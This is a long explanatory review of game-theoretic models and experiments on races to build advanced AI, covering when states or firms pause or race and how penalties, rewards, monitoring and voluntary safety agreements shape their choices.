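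Under Trust, reassurance can be enough to make both states pause. The more they fear a catastrophe, the less confident each needs to be that the other will pause. At C = 3 a state should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 48% likely to do so, and at C = 6 the threshold falls to 13%. Inspectors who could make each state moderately confident that the other will pause would change the outcome without punishing or paying anyone.

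Preventing subversion requires a threat or promise aimed at the laggard alone. With C = 2 and a lead of 0.2, the frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice. The frontrunner pauses, but the laggard gains 0.09 by racing, so an expected penalty slightly above 0.09 would stop it. The frontrunner could instead promise the laggard 0.35 if the frontrunner wins safely. The laggard would then rather pause, and the frontrunner's expected payoff would rise from 0.51 to 0.57 even after the transfer. But a winner that dominated its rival would have little reason to keep the promise, so the promise needs backing that still holds after the frontrunner wins.

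In Safe Harmony both states pause anyway, so a threat adds nothing.

The boundaries depend heavily on the assumptions. At equal capability, either reducing W from 1 to 0.7 or raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the first boundary from 1.6 to about 0.8. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but someone always wins in their formulas, so σ measures how much luck matters. They also assume that a mutual pause ends with one of the states building superintelligence safely, so a permanent moratorium would need a different payoff.

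The preprint argues that C is rising, at least in people's minds. It cites opinion polls, the more than 30,000 signatures on the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, and the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks that year. This is good evidence of growing concern, but C is the cost of a catastrophe relative to the value of winning, and governments may also have come to value winning more.

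### Whether a worse catastrophe deters

In both models, fear of a worse catastrophe makes restraint more attractive. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2026, current draft; first released December 2025) argues that such fear does not make restraint more attractive once a race is under way.

Two states compete to deploy an AGI worth V. Deploying it costs I. It works safely with probability π, and otherwise causes a catastrophe that costs each state D. If the state that deploys first takes the whole prize, the payoffs are

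leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D.

A state deploys as soon as leading is better than following. The harm from a catastrophe, D, appears in both payoffs and cancels out, so the state deploys once V > I/π, however large D is.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where π is the chance that a first strike destroys the other side's arsenal. Here a state that waits gets 0, because the fear of retaliation keeps the peace. Striking first pays only if πV − (1 − π)D − I is above 0, or

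V > (I + (1 − π)D)/π,

and this threshold rises with D. With I = 1 and π = 0.8, it is 3.75 for D = 10 and 26.25 for D = 100. The threshold in the AI race is 1.25 in both cases.

A state without rivals would apply the higher threshold to AGI too. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because states in it deploy even though they expect a net loss. At V = 2 and D = 10, for example, the leader expects −1.4, which is still better than the follower's −2. Tan's proof that the region widens with D subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order, but the conclusion is right, because only the higher threshold rises with D.

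Much depends on what happens if a state waits. In the nuclear case Tan assumes that nobody then attacks, and in the AI case that the rival then deploys. Let ρ be the probability that the rival deploys if one waits, and let both states get 0 if neither deploys. The threshold becomes (I + (1 − ρ)(1 − π)D)/π, which covers both of his cases and those in between:

| Cost of catastrophe | Rival certain to deploy (ρ = 1) | Even chance (ρ = 0.5) | Rival certain to wait (ρ = 0) |
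|---|---|---|---|
| D = 10 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| D = 100 | 1.25 | 13.75 | 26.25 |

Tan defends his model on the grounds that it begins when the race is already under way, so the rival accelerates by default. If so, ρ is close to 1 and he is right that fear alone will not stop either state. But a threat or promise that lowered ρ to 0.5 would make fear of catastrophe influence both states' decisions again.

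He also assumes that nobody can retaliate, because a successful AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else. If retaliation were possible, and followed deployment with probability q, equal harm to both sides would cancel out, as the catastrophe does. But if it harmed the leader more than the retaliator, by an amount K, the threshold at ρ = 1 would be (I + qK)/π. An expected difference (qK) of 2 would raise the threshold from 1.25 to 3.75.

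Whether the assumption holds depends on how quickly AGI would produce military dominance. A nuclear-armed state would still have its missiles when its rival deployed AGI. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) presents competing views on whether AGI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive capabilities more widely. Even if the state's arsenal survived, it would deter the rival only if the rival believed the state would use nuclear weapons to punish it for deploying AGI.

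Tan's remedies treat the leader and the follower differently. For D = 10, a planner who counted both states' losses would wait until V reached 6.25. The competing states would wait as long if the leader had to forfeit a bond of 20 for deploying an unsafe system, or if the follower received 40% of the prize. Tan wants the leader to post the bond in advance and lose it for deploying without a safety certificate, because nobody could collect after a global catastrophe. He concedes that no one could afford a bond worth twice the cost of global ruin, but a smaller one would also raise the threshold.

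A developer that thinks it is safer than its rival has an extra reason to go first. If it puts its own chance of success at 0.8 and the rival's at 0.75, its threshold falls from about 0.6 at D = 10 to zero at D = 20, so greater danger now makes it hurry. The rival could slow it down by proving that its own precautions are equally good.

### Stopping where a rival can see it

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, also study a catastrophe that harms everyone, but let each firm respond when the other stops. Both firms advance at the same speed until each stops for good. The danger comes from developing the technology, not using it, so a firm that stops still earns money from what it has built.

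If another month of work would raise a firm's profits by 3% and carry a 2% risk of ending them, the firm keeps working even if its rival has stopped. Once the risk exceeds the gain, it would rather stop if its rival stops too. If each firm can immediately see what the other does, neither continues past this point, because each knows that if it stops, its rival will have no reason to continue alone and will stop as well. A greater risk makes the firms stop earlier, the opposite of Tan's result, because here one firm's decision to stop leads the other to stop.

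If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster, since neither can expect the other to respond in time. Faster detection rules this out but tempts each firm to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where each firm suspects that its rival will never stop. With little trust, the firms always race to disaster. With moderate trust, both immediate stopping and endless racing are possible, and somewhat faster monitoring can make things worse at first, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop. Monitoring has to be fast enough to make stopping first safe.

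A model in which firms cannot restart after stopping gives them a commitment that real developers would have to create themselves. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by contrast, two firms can change speed at any time while safety research gradually raises the level of capability that is safe. Equally capable firms may both pause if they are not too far above the safe level, but race if they are further above it. The firms could also race forever, even when the safe level rises almost as fast as they can advance. In this model, an agreement to pause is easier to sustain before capabilities are far above the safe level.

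### Committing to go slowly

A firm may also slow its rivals by committing to slow down first. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If one firm convincingly commits to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too, according to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three researchers work. This can leave every firm better off.

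A simplified example shows how this can happen. Two firms each divide their resources between speed and safety. A firm's chance of arriving first is its share of the two firms' total speed, and if it arrives first, its chance of doing so safely is the share of its resources that it spends on safety. A firm gets 1 if it arrives first and safely, and 0 otherwise. If both choose freely, each spends a third of its resources on speed, and the chance of disaster is 33%.

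Suppose the first firm commits to spending only 28% on speed. The second firm is now more likely to win, so extra speed adds less to its chances and it would lose more in an accident. Its best choice falls to 32%, and the chance of disaster falls to 30%. The first firm's expected payoff rises from 0.333 to 0.337, and the second's rises to 0.363. Without the commitment, the first firm would respond to its rival's slowdown by going back to 33%, and the rival would foresee this.

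In the example, the rival slows only about a quarter as much as the firm that bound itself, and it gains more. Each firm would therefore like the other to bind itself first, much as Fudenberg and Koh's firms would each like to stop second. A government could go first instead. The Harris School reports that a public AI project designed for safety could also encourage private competitors to be more careful.

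Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that firms shift resources from safety to speed as the number of firms grows. Beyond a critical number, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. They do so "because other firms are racing," Dziuda explained, and they would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they took part. Tan's follower is in the same position. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of disaster depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. With few firms, more resources may leave more for safety, so a government that punished racing by cutting off chips could make the remaining work more dangerous.

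Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competing firms may deploy too early to gain a first-mover advantage, but may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. In the second case, there is already too little early deployment, and a threat against it would discourage it further.

### Telling the situations apart

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said he thought he would. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh take this to suggest that each firm would prefer to slow down if its rivals did the same.

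That would make it a trust dilemma. But a developer in a prisoner's dilemma could give the same answers, because it too prefers a general pause to a general race. The two dilemmas differ in whether a developer would keep racing once it was sure that the others had paused, and neither man has been in that position.

According to the models, a government choosing between penalties, promises and inspections would first need to know how much a lone racer would gain, how much of the damage it would bear itself, and how soon its rivals would notice and respond. These quantities have to be estimated from outside the models. For example, nobody has measured c in RAND's model, which, with the illustrative values used above for A, B and x, gives a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 2 and a trust dilemma if it is above 2.

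## Models of punishment, reward and voluntary safety agreements

In the race models so far, each developer chooses the best response to what it expects its rival to do. Evolutionary game theory assumes instead that players tend to copy strategies that earn more. Players in a population of, say, 100 meet in pairs, and each follows a fixed strategy such as "always be safe". Occasionally a player compares its average payoff with another's and copies the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βd)), where d is how much more the other earns and β is how closely players follow payoffs. If the other earns 30 more, the player copies it 57% of the time at β = 0.01 and almost always at β = 1. Players also sometimes try a strategy at random. The modeller then calculates how much of the time each strategy prevails in the long run.

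### A race among imitators

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to a race for supremacy in some field of AI. In each round, each of two developers either follows safety precautions or skips them. Most of the examples use the values below.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| b | Market income per round, which the developers share in proportion to their speed | 4 |
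| c | Cost of safety precautions per round | 1 |
| s | Speed of a developer that skips safety (a safe one has speed 1) | 1.5 |
| W | Rounds a safe developer needs to finish | 100 |
| B | Prize for finishing first, which the developers split if they tie | 10,000 |
| p_r | Chance that a developer that always skips safety loses everything | Varies |
| p_fo | Chance per round that someone exposes unsafe work, which costs the developer that round's income | Varies |

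A developer that skips safety in half its rounds runs half the risk p_r. The model averages payoffs over the rounds of the race, so developers also gain by finishing sooner. With p_fo at zero, the formulas give these payoffs per round:

| Risk p_r | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 61.6 | 121.9 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 51 | 30.8 | 61.0 | 0.6 |
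| 75% | 51 | 19.3 | 38.1 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 51 | 7.7 | 15.2 | 0.6 |

At a risk of 60%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 75% it is a trust dilemma, because a developer with a safe rival would lose by skipping safety. Unsafe conduct spreads in both cases. At 75%, in a population split evenly between the two strategies, unsafe developers have an average payoff of 29 and safe ones 26. At 90%, the unsafe average falls to 11, and safe conduct spreads.

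If the prize is large enough for b and c not to matter, two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones when

p_r > 1 − 1/s,

and safe conduct spreads when

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

For s = 1.5 these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where developers would all do better by being safe but become unsafe by copying each other. Han and colleagues think regulation is needed only in this zone. Above 78%, developers become safe without it. Below 33%, they earn more if they all skip safety, so in the model a rule that makes them safer in this low-risk zone is over-regulation.

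That conclusion is based only on the developers' payoffs. A 30% chance of disaster is acceptable in the model because a developer can lose no more than its own gains. The thresholds stay the same if the racing developers share the damage, but the model leaves out harm to the public. If a disaster in a race between two unsafe developers also harmed the public by as much as the prize is worth, skipping safety would be better for developers and the public combined only below a risk of about 17%, halving the low-risk zone.

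In Han and colleagues' model, a conditional threat makes no difference in a short race. The model includes developers that start safe and then copy their rival's last move, a strategy that often sustains cooperation in repeated games. But an unsafe developer gains half a step in the first round, and that lead wins the whole prize even though its rival then matches its speed. The threat to accelerate in RAND's model could work because AGI might not arrive before the rival responded, whereas in this short race the head start always decides the winner.

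Adding developers enlarges the dilemma zone and eliminates the zone where safe conduct spreads on its own, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, and that developer then wins.

In a long race, the prize matters less than market income, the cost of safety and the chance of exposure. If a safe developer needs a million rounds to win, for example, the prize adds only 0.01 per round to its payoff. Safe conduct then tends to spread, even in some cases where developers would earn more if they all took risks. Han and colleagues would encourage risk-taking in those cases, for example by monitoring less. The same penalty could therefore help or harm depending on how near the prize is, and developers disagree about how near it is.

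### Punishing and rewarding rivals

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, added developers that punish. A punisher always develops safely. If its rival skipped safety in the last round, the punisher slows the rival down but loses some of its own speed. It might do this by reporting misconduct to the authorities or refusing to collaborate.

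In one of the paper's cases, both sides lose three quarters of the unsafe developer's speed. With s = 1.5, the unsafe developer slows to 0.375 and the punisher stops altogether. The unsafe developer still wins, but after about 264 rounds instead of 67. Punishers do better than unsafe developers when

p_r > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r),

where r is the number of rounds the punished race lasts. The threshold is about 56%, compared with 78% without punishment. If each side lost at least 1.5, neither would ever finish, and punishers would do better throughout the dilemma zone. Punishment can work at this price because punishers rarely pay it once they are common. They finish their races with each other in the normal time, while an unsafe developer among them hardly progresses.

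Punishers in the model follow a fixed rule, whereas a strategic firm would hesitate to wreck its own chances to punish a rival. Credibility is still a problem because, when nobody is unsafe, safe developers that never punish earn as much as punishers and can gradually replace them. Unsafe developers then return, and the population keeps cycling among the three strategies.

Over-regulation appears when punishing slows the punisher a little and the unsafe developer a lot. Suppose it cuts the punisher's speed from 1 to 0.7 and the unsafe developer's from 1.5 to 0.5, so the punisher wins the race. Punishers then take over even at a risk of 10%, where two developers would each earn 69 if both were unsafe but earn 51 when both are safe.

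A rewarder is also always safe, but it speeds up a safe rival at a cost to itself. If the reward adds g to the rival's speed and costs the giver h, rewarders do better than unsafe developers when

p_r > 1 − (1 + g − h)/(3s).

Rewards therefore help only if the recipient gains more speed than the rewarder loses, whereas punishment can work even when it hurts both sides equally. In another of the paper's examples, with g = 3 and h = 1.5, the threshold falls from 78% to 44%. Rewarders stay rare because other safe developers accept their help and give none. But rewarders can displace unsafe developers, and ordinary safe developers then displace the rewarders.

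In the dilemma zone, Han and colleagues find punishment at least as effective as reward, except where giving a reward slows the giver a lot but speeds up the recipient much more. In the low-risk zone, rewards do better because they do not stop unsafe developers from taking over again. They therefore recommend rewards when a technology's risk is unknown and penalties when it is clearly high.

The example with g = 3 is generous, however. Two rewarders would move at 2.5, faster than any unsafe developer, so the reward largely removes the conflict between speed and safety that caused the dilemma. It also speeds up safe development, which would not satisfy a government that wanted to slow development down.

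### Agreements that developers may refuse

To avoid over-regulation, a regulator would need to know the risk before deciding whether to punish. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes leaving this decision to the developers. Before a race, two developers can agree to act safely. The agreement takes effect only if both join, and only a developer that joins and then breaks it is punished. A developer that refuses to join can skip safety precautions without punishment.

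| Strategy | Joins? | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Punishing member (PS) | Yes | Safe if the rival joins, unsafe if not; punishes a member that cheats |
| Non-punishing member (AS-in) | Yes | The same, but never punishes |
| Cheat (AU-in) | Yes | Always unsafe |
| Safe outsider (AS-out) | No | Always safe |
| Unsafe outsider (AU-out) | No | Always unsafe |

Unsafe developers outside the agreement prevail when risk is low, members who punish prevail in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and safe developers outside the agreement prevail when risk is higher. Developers therefore mostly end up with whichever behavior, safe or unsafe, earns them more.

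The agreement can spread when its members earn more than unsafe outsiders. At a risk of 60%, a member that meets an unsafe outsider also skips safety, and each gets 30.8. Two members who meet get 51, minus the cost of making the agreement. If that cost is below about 20, members earn more than unsafe outsiders without punishing them. At a risk of 20%, two unsafe outsiders get 61.6, so members earn less and become less common. The agreement can therefore spread only if members skip safety when their opponent does, and if they gain more from mutual safety than the cost of joining.

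A voluntary safety agreement also needs a way to stop cheats, and it matters who does the punishing. If punishing a cheat slows the member by 0.3 and the cheat by 1, the member wins the race. If it slows both by 1, the member stops while the cheat continues at half speed and eventually takes the prize, so some cheats survive.

An institution outside the race, such as the European Union, can slow the cheat without slowing the honest member. If it reduces the cheat's speed by 1, the cheat moves at 0.5 and loses to the honest member, which moves at 1. If it reduces the cheat's speed by only 0.5, both move at 1, and the cheat still wins the whole prize because of its first-round lead. With the values above, cheating an honest member would then benefit the cheat at any risk below about 50%. This may be why Han and colleagues find that a weaker institutional penalty works less well in the dilemma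 zone. Otherwise they report similar results for punishment by peers and by institutions. An institution that punishes all unsafe developers, including those that never joined the agreement, again causes over-regulation at low risk.

The institution in this model always detects and punishes cheating, and the model ignores the cost of doing so. More recent models let regulators choose whether to enforce the rules. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), users can decide whether to trust an AI system based on the regulator's reputation. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators who may investigate developers or regulators, and cites an earlier result that safe development required users to base their trust on how effective regulators were. Users who can refuse a product give a regulator a reason to enforce its rules. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models repeated interactions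 between users and developers instead of the usual single decision to adopt a system, and warns that competitive pressure may let companies shift increasing risk onto users.

Regulation can also fail when its requirements are too weak or apply to the wrong company. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, model one company that builds a base model and another that adapts it for a particular use. Badly designed minimum requirements can lower overall safety because the first company relies on the safety work the second is legally required to do. For example, a base-model developer that used to spend 6 on safety might spend only 1 once its customer had to spend 4, so the total would fall from 6 to 5. Better-designed rules make the product safer and leave both companies better off.

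### Paying for restraint with knowledge

A leading developer could also reward a rival for staying out of the most dangerous part of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models such a bargain between two states. Its title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries with civil nuclear power. Most of these countries have given up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

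In each period, each state decides whether to pay for AI research. Research may produce a discovery, which brings immediate benefits, and it may cause an accident that harms both states. Nobody knows in advance whether a discovery will turn out to be "transformative AI", which ends the race, benefits the winner in every later period and harms the loser.

Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research, and the leader shares an older discovery each time it makes a new one. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, both race from then on.

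The leader's offer to share knowledge can remove the laggard's motive to race, because the laggard gets a growing stock of useful knowledge without doing the research itself and gives up only a chance of winning that may have been small. Accidents are also less frequent, since only the leader does research and it shares only what it has already tested. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first.

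The leader can withdraw the offer at any time, but it gains little by doing so while the laggard is still a serious rival. Sharing each discovery keeps the gap between them constant, so a laggard that stops receiving knowledge can resume the race no further behind than when it stopped racing. If the leader paid money instead, the gap would grow until the laggard was too far behind to threaten the leader, which could then stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will start racing earlier, and a leader that foresees that will stop paying earlier still, until no bargain is possible. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard can take the money and race. Payments work in some versions of the model, for example when discoveries are rare enough for the gap to grow slowly.

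Some bargains are possible only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race, and a leader three or more ahead prefers not to share. Both accept only at a gap of two. In this example, the laggard loses 4 per period if it loses the race. If it lost only 1, no gap would allow a bargain, because the leader would have less to fear from a race. Higher stakes can therefore make a bargain easier to reach. When ordinary discoveries bring little benefit, a laggard far enough behind may give up without any reward.

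Neither side needs perfect inspections. For some parameter values, the bargain holds even if the leader cannot see the laggard's research at all, since secret research costs money and an accident would reveal it. But the bargain depends on neither side knowing that the race is almost over. If both knew that the leader was one discovery from winning, they would also know that a laggard two discoveries behind had little chance of catching up. The laggard's threat to race would then be much weaker, and the leader would have less reason to share.

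Shared knowledge also cannot be taken back. It preserves the laggard's ability to race, which deters the leader from breaking the agreement but could help a laggard that cheats. The nuclear precedent is disputed for this reason. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* notes a debate over whether the IAEA regime has done more harm than good. Stafford and Trager cite studies finding that states given civil nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue weapons, although one of those studies also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

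### Whether imitation describes AI companies

Stafford and Trager object that the evolutionary race model leaves out strategic choice and relies on a kind of natural selection to weed out unsafe developers. Only a handful of companies build the most capable systems, and they employ people to anticipate what the others will do. Imitation also takes time. A population can learn from many patent races which strategies succeed, but a race that gave its winner a decisive strategic advantage would happen only once.

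Han and colleagues had already dealt with part of this in their original paper, three years before Stafford and Trager's draft. They argued that there was no easily accessible data on the race, so they offered a baseline for others to extend. Their main results hold for races with more than two developers, and including developers that respond to their rivals does not change the outcome of a short race. But developers in the larger races still learn by copying, and the paper tests only a simple response to rivals. The 2021 paper on incentives does not model developers that adjust their speed as the race unfolds or choose a level of safety between all and nothing, leaving both for later work. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, concede that earlier race models often left out developers that start unsafe and then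 respond to their rival's last move. They fit a model that includes such developers to the choices of human players. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends their game to more than two companies.

A better defence is that some of the results don't depend on developers imitating each other. The lower threshold, 1 − 1/s, comes only from comparing what a pair of safe developers earns with what a pair of unsafe ones earns. The upper threshold, 1 − 1/(3s), is also the point at which a calculating developer would choose safety if it thought its rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe. But the cycles and the rarity of rewarders do depend on imitation.

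The two approaches can also lead to different policies. At a risk of 75%, the imitation model predicts that developers will become unsafe, which implies a need for regulation. With the same payoffs, a calculating developer would choose safety if it thought its rival was at least 59% likely to do the same, in which case inspections might be enough.

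## What laboratory and survey experiments show

Race models assume that developers choose by a particular rule, such as imitation or calculation. Experimenters can observe how people choose, but their participants have mostly been students, online workers and members of the public.

### People playing an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han turned the evolutionary race model into an online game. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a platform for paid research, and 340 of them finished. Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round both chose safe or unsafe development, then saw the other's choice. A safe choice moved a company forward by one step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and a tie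 split the prize.

Unsafe development also earned more points in each round. Two safe companies earned 1 point each and two unsafe ones earned 2 each. If only one was unsafe, it earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The drawback was that the winner, but not the loser, might suffer a setback at the end and lose everything it had earned in the race. A winner that had always been unsafe faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game, and one that had been unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

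Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered the prediction that people would choose safe development more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but from the second round on, participants chose unsafe development 56% of the time in both versions. Participants' general attitude to risk, which the experimenters measured with a choice between gambles, did not predict their choices.

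In the 10% version, which the experimenters added later, the figure was 64%. But 69% of that version's participants were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version. In regressions that controlled for nationality, sex, age and attitude to risk, the differences between the three versions were not statistically significant.

The rules may explain why even a 90% risk deterred so few people. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds, which is the expected length, and the rival is always safe. A participant who is also always safe ties and earns 59 points. A participant who makes a single unsafe choice wins the whole prize at a risk of only 10%, for an average of 99 points. The penalty grew with each unsafe choice, but one could be enough to win. A regulator whose fines rose in proportion to the amount of racing would have the same problem.

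Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that falling behind drives people to unsafe choices, but their evidence is weak. In their fullest regression, people who were further behind were more likely to choose unsafe development if both players had just been safe (p = 0.048). The result is no longer significant if the regression leaves out each person's first choice (p = 0.113). In a simpler regression, people who were ahead chose unsafe development slightly more often, but not significantly so. The experimenters also turned to these analyses only after their registered predictions had failed.

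The evidence that people respond to what their rival does is stronger. For a participant who had just been safe, a rival's unsafe choice nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round, equivalent to a rise in probability from 50% to about 65%. However, the same pattern could appear if some pairs were less safe than others throughout. In the preregistered type of regression, which gives each pair its own baseline, the odds rose by only a third and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

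Nobody in this experiment could threaten, punish or make a binding promise. The setback came by chance, so nobody had to decide whether to impose it or had reason to doubt it. The experiment therefore gives some idea of how people race without threats or pledges, but it cannot show whether either would have slowed them down. Fernández Domingos and Han propose testing commitment, monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns next. Until someone does, the evidence on punishment and promises has to come from games without a race.

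### Agreements and costly punishment

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, studied groups that shared a resource, such as a fishery, which everyone was tempted to overuse. Some groups could talk and agree on a plan but could not enforce it, some could pay to fine each other but could not talk, and some could do both. Talking helped a lot even without fines, though agreements were more fragile when each person had more to invest and so could do more damage by cheating. Fines without talk achieved little, because the cost of fining used up what the group gained. Groups that agreed on a plan and also chose to have fines came close to the best possible result.

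The same people played together throughout this experiment and did not know when it would end, so a person who paid to fine a cheat could hope to benefit later. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) tests whether people would punish even without that hope. In it, 112 students played in groups of four. In each of ten rounds, every student received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a joint project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 to every member, so the students faced a prisoner's dilemma in which contributing a token cost its owner 0.6 but earned the group 1.6.

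In one version, students could see what the others had contributed and then pay to punish them. One punishment point cost one token and removed 10% of the target's earnings for that round, while ten points cost 30 tokens and removed all of them. Some groups stayed together for all ten rounds. In other sessions, the experimenters reshuffled the groups after every round.

If the students had cared only about money, their threats would have been empty. Nobody would pay to punish in the last round, everyone would foresee this, and by the same reasoning nobody would punish or contribute in any earlier round. The average contributions, out of 20 tokens, were very different:

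| Groups | No punishment, all rounds | No punishment, last round | Punishment, all rounds | Punishment, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled every round | 3.7 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Same members throughout | 7.5 | 3.2 | 17.0 | 18.2 |

Contributions jumped as soon as the experimenters introduced punishment and dropped as soon as they removed it. In the groups that stayed together, 82.5% of students contributed everything in the last round. Results were much the same in two further sessions in which nobody met the same person twice.

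Fehr and Gächter think anger made the threat believable, since someone angry enough may prefer to punish even at a loss. They asked 33 other students to imagine meeting someone who had contributed 2 tokens when the rest of the group had contributed 14 to 18. The students' median anger was 6 on a scale from 1 to 7.

The punishment was also severe enough to make free riding unprofitable. In a fixed group whose other members each contributed 17 tokens, a student who contributed nothing would save about 10 tokens. Students who fell that far below the average received 6.8 punishment points, which would make this student lose about 27 tokens. If free riding had saved three times as much, the same punishment would no longer have deterred it.

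Groups took several rounds to benefit from this cooperation. In the first round, students who could punish earned about 40% less than students who could not, because they spent heavily on punishing each other. Fixed groups were better off with punishment from the fourth round on, and reshuffled groups only from the ninth.

### When people punish the cooperative

People can also be punished for contributing. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports a similar game played by 1,120 students in 16 cities. The groups stayed together for ten rounds, and each token spent on punishment took three from its target. In some cities, students punished almost only those who had contributed less than they had, but in others they punished people who had contributed as much or more just as harshly as those who had contributed less.

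Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. With punishment, the average contribution ranged from 5.7 tokens in Athens to 18 in Boston. Melbourne averaged 4.9 tokens without punishment and 14.1 with it, while Athens averaged 6.4 without it. Students contributed less in cities where they punished cooperators more, with a correlation of −0.90.

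Punishing cooperators creates the same assurance problem, because it raises q′, the chance of suffering the penalty despite holding back. Herrmann and colleagues found that in cities where this antisocial punishment was common, low contributors hardly increased their contributions after others punished them.

Revenge probably explains part of this antisocial punishment, since in most cities students who had just been punished then punished cooperators more. Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries where the rule of law was weak and people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. With only 16 groups of students, it is hard to say which of these differences between countries matters.

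The students could not see who had punished them, so they could only guess whom to take revenge on. AI developers would often know which rival had reported them to a regulator, and could retaliate with lawsuits or complaints. Herrmann and colleagues see such revenge as one reason modern societies leave punishment to the state.

### Rewards compared with punishments

*Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, 2011) combined 187 results from 76 papers on games of this kind. It measured each effect as d, the difference between average cooperation with and without the incentive, divided by the standard deviation. Rewards had an average effect of 0.51 and punishments 0.70. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person offered rewards cooperates more than about 70% of people without the incentive, and for punishments the figure is about 76%. The difference between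 rewards and punishments was not statistically significant, so these experiments give no clear reason to prefer threats to promises.

Incentives worked better when the person who gave them had to pay for them. Balliet and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that someone who gives up money to punish a cheat seems to care about the group. If they are right, a government that loses a useful supplier by punishing a developer may also persuade other developers that it is serious. But costly and free incentives were mostly tested in different experiments, which may have differed in other ways too.

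Incentives from other players and from an authority were equally effective on average. This is consistent with the case for leaving punishment to the state, because an authority in a laboratory has no rivals to take revenge on. Punishment worked better in groups that stayed together than in groups that met once or changed every round. This favors punishment among a handful of AI companies that compete repeatedly, unless they expect the next round to decide the contest.

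The review excluded experiments that used reward and punishment at the same time, so it does not test whether their effects add up as they do in the basic game. It also does not show that either is worth the money. Balliet and colleagues caution that incentives can increase cooperation and still be inefficient, given the cost of monitoring people and paying for the incentives.

### Whether the public punishes a broken word

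Public pledges depend on a different kind of punishment, the audience cost that a leader incurs by backing down. The political scientist Michael Tomz tested for it in a survey experiment published in 2007. American adults read about a country that had sent its army to take over a neighbour. In one version the US president stayed out, and in another he threatened to use force and then did nothing. Respondents disapproved more of the president who made the empty threat, and their disapproval increased with how far he had escalated before backing down.

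However, only one of the two presidents had threatened force, so they differed in more than consistency. In 2016 Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger separated disapproval of the inconsistency from disapproval of the threat itself. They found that some people object to the threat, and concluded that earlier experiments may have overestimated how much the public cares about inconsistency. This fits Snyder and Borghard's doubts about audience costs in actual crises.

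Respondents in these surveys learn exactly what the president said and did, though real leaders often keep their threats vague. The surveys measure only whether the public disapproves, not whether a foreign government would expect that disapproval and therefore believe the threat. An AI company's staff and investors would also have much more at stake in a broken promise to pause than a survey respondent does.

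### From participants to AI developers

The most obvious difference between these experiments and real competition among AI developers is the size of the stakes. The prize in the AI race game was £2, and the students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment earned about $34 each on average. People may be happy to give up a few tokens to punish someone who annoys them, but a minister who wants to close an AI company has to persuade colleagues and lawyers, and her anger may fade before they agree. AI developers would also gain far more from cheating, so deterring them would require a far larger penalty.

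Participants also knew immediately and exactly what the others had done, whereas an AI developer could hide a training run or claim that a slow month was a deliberate pause. Fehr and Gächter's groups needed several rounds of punishment before they were better off. If a round is the time it takes to train a new model, a few rounds could take years, and the race might end before the threat had produced a net benefit.

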